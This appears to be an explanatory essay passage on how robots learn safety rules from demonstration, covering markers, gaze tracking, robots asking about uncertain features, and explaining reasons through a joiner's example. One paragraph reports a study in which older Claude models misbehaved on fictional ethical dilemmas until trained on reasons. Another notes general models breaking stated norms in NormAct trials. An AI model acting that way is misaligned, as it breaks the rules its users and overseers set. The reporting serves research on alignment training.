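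The joiner needs only one sentence to rule out the idea that a plug has to be hung up, but the robot needs a great deal of earlier training to use that sentence. In the main simulations, Hwang and colleagues trained the reward model on 40 preferences, with ten demonstrations of each. The marks also don't show how strongly a feature matters, or whether it is a preference the robot may trade for speed or a constraint it must never break.

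### Markers and gaze

On a crowded bench, a teacher may find it easier to mark an object than to describe it. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), teachers can stick small cubes with printed patterns on the objects that matter. They can also name objects while demonstrating. These cues help when two objects always appear together. If a bowl is always 10 cm to the left of a cup, "go to the cup" and "go 10 cm to the right of the bowl" produce identical movements, so no number of such demonstrations will show which one the teacher meant.

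The software blacks out everything in the camera images except the objects the teacher has marked or named, then trains a policy on what remains. It also trains the network to work out the markers' positions from the images. Finally, another network learns to extract the same information from the full images, so the robot can work without markers or instructions.

In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block that had always been on the left or right of the table in training. After 120 demonstrations, it almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time.

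Dai and colleagues tested whether markers were worth the extra effort. Ten people each had five minutes to teach a physical arm to put a cup under a coffee machine using markers and speech, and five minutes to teach it without them. They gave about nine demonstrations with the extra information and about eleven without it. The researchers pooled the demonstrations from each method and trained robots on seven minutes' worth. Robots trained with the extra information succeeded more than 77% of the time, compared with about 40% for ordinary cloning.

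This is good evidence that a few seconds spent on markers can help more than another demonstration. But because the results were pooled, we can't tell how much they depended on the teacher, and eight of the ten teachers had worked with robots before.

A marker on the saw's own plug would keep the robot from starting on the nut just because a sander's plug was on the hook. The marker wouldn't show why the joiner used the hook, because the plug matters whether it has to hang there or only stay in sight. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher may forget to mark an essential object or may mark an irrelevant one. If the joiner forgets to mark the guard, the software will black it out during training, and the robot may learn less about it than it would have from plain video.

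An eye tracker can collect hints without asking the teacher to choose them. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, turn a demonstrator's gaze into a map $g$ that is brightest where she is looking. The map also includes fainter spots for where she looked just before and just after. Training then minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{cloning}} + \lambda\,\lVert a - g \rVert^{2},$$

where $a$ is a map of which parts of the image most activate the network, and $\lambda$ sets how much the gaze counts. The network therefore learns to respond most strongly to the areas that the demonstrator looked at. The robot doesn't need an eye tracker once training is over.

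The tests used 15 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, the cue that had misled de Haan and colleagues' policies. With the teacher's gaze added, scores averaged 27.1% higher than with plain cloning, while the best rival method gained 17.9%. But gaze didn't always make up for the misleading cue. In Demon Attack, plain cloning scored 734 without the printed action and 263 with it, and adding gaze raised the second score only to 437. In simulated driving, the improvement was about 8%.

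Recording gaze takes the joiner almost no extra effort once she has an eye tracker, and it helped in two of the games even when only a fifth of the training data included it. It can help the robot ignore a poster on the wall or a towel in the background. It is less useful for telling safety steps from habits, because she probably looks at the hook while hanging up the plug and may pull the plug out by feel. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also didn't design the method for the copycat problem, so it may not help a robot that keeps sweeping because it was already sweeping.

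### Answering the learner's questions

The joiner could let the learner work out what he doesn't understand and ask about it. Merker and colleagues built a system that does this for the robot with the coffee cup. A language model first removes features that nobody would care about in this task, such as the distance from a fork. The system then uses about ten demonstrations to calculate how much each remaining feature, such as the distance from the laptop, varies. It compares these figures with simulations of demonstrators who either controlled the feature or neglected it, and works out which features the teacher most likely neglected.

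The robot then names the feature, with a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. It gives these more weight when learning about that feature, and the original ones more weight for everything else. In simulation, this usually improved the learned reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features.

In the user study, twelve people guided a physical robot arm carrying a mug. They knew from the start that the arm had to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid electronics and people. The robot asked each person for more demonstrations in three ways. The table shows how much the learned reward then improved, on a scale where 1 is the whole gap between the worst and best available routes.

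| How the robot asked | Average change |
|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.018 |
| Performed the task as it currently understood it | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

Extra demonstrations helped only when the robot had named the feature, and then by only about 2% of the scale. Even that gain depended on how much weight each demonstration got. When Merker and colleagues weighted all the demonstrations equally, the result for the named feature fell to −0.017. When they gave the right weights to the demonstrations from all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically reliable. The question may therefore help mainly by identifying for the robot what the next demonstration is about.

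The robot in the study always named the right feature, so the result doesn't show how well the system finds the gaps in real people's teaching. People who saw the robot perform the task often misjudged what it had failed to learn. But participants didn't find teaching less tiring when the robot named the feature, and only five of the twelve liked that method best, the same number who preferred to see the robot's attempt first. Concentrating on one feature also made people less consistent about the others. For example, a joiner answering a question about the plug might forget to clear the bench.

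This system relies on variation between demonstrations, so it can't work from just one and would probably never ask about a hook that the joiner uses every time.

A learner with one demonstration needs another way to choose questions. He could look for a situation where his possible explanations lead to different actions. "Hang it up" and "keep it in sight" do so only where the hook is hidden, so asking at the joiner's own bench would waste her time. At the other bench, he can learn which is right from one short answer, but only because he had already thought of both. He won't ask about gloves unless something other than the demonstration has made him think of them.

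### Explaining the reasons

The joiner can answer a question with a rule or with a reason. "Unplug the saw first" is enough for tomorrow's job on the same saw. "Make sure nobody can start the blade while you're touching it" takes no longer to say and covers many more situations:

| New situation | What the learner can work out from the reason |
|---|---|
| The saw runs on a battery | Take the battery out |
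| The saw's cable goes straight into the wall | Switch off the supply and lock the switch |
| A colleague reaches for the plug halfway through | Stop the colleague, or take his hands off the blade |
| The only hook is behind a cabinet | Keep the plug somewhere he can see it |

The learner can't work out what to do in any of these cases from the rule alone. The third row is the case that distinguishes "unplug first" from "keep it unplugged". But the learner needs to know how batteries and isolating switches work to use the reason.

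*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) suggests that training a language model on reasons can carry over further than training it on examples. The experiment used older versions of Claude, the company's AI model. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test, but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents that set out how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

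The first result is like that of a robot that passes a test at familiar benches and fails elsewhere, but the experiment supports only a limited conclusion about robots. Advice, documents and stories differ from test cases in more than the reasons they contain, so some of the benefit could come from their variety. The models had also been trained on a great deal of text about right and wrong, and the later training may have worked by drawing on that. A robot that plans with a language model could benefit in the same way, but a policy trained only on images and movements has nothing to connect the joiner's words to.

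A robot that understands the reason still has to act on it. The general models in NormAct broke a norm in more than a third of trials even when the instruction stated the rule outright, and GPT-6 Astra couldn't reliably pull out a plug. Kutasov and colleagues changed their models through training, whereas a joiner who explains herself once is relying on the robot to apply a single sentence at the right moment.

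### What the expert doesn't notice

All these methods are limited by what the teacher is aware of, though gaze is a partial exception. A joiner who has pulled out the plug ten thousand times may do it without thinking, so she won't slow down for it, put a marker on it or mention it. She may have to work hard to discover that she follows a rule, even if explaining it then takes only a second.

Other people can make it easier for a teacher to notice the rules she follows. A beginner can watch her and ask about everything that seems odd, or a colleague from another workshop can point out what they do differently. She may also notice a rule when a learner breaks it, as a crew on a British building site did when a researcher attached a crane's hook the wrong way round.

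She may also be wrong about her own reasons. If the apprentice asks about the hook and she has never thought about it, she might invent a safety rule, and he could not tell it from a real one. A sincere explanation can be mistaken too, but he can check it. If she says that she sweeps so that nobody breathes in the dust, an apprentice who knows that sweeping throws dust into the air can see that the broom defeats her purpose, and use the vacuum cleaner instead. A clearer demonstration of sweeping would only have made him surer that he should use the broom.
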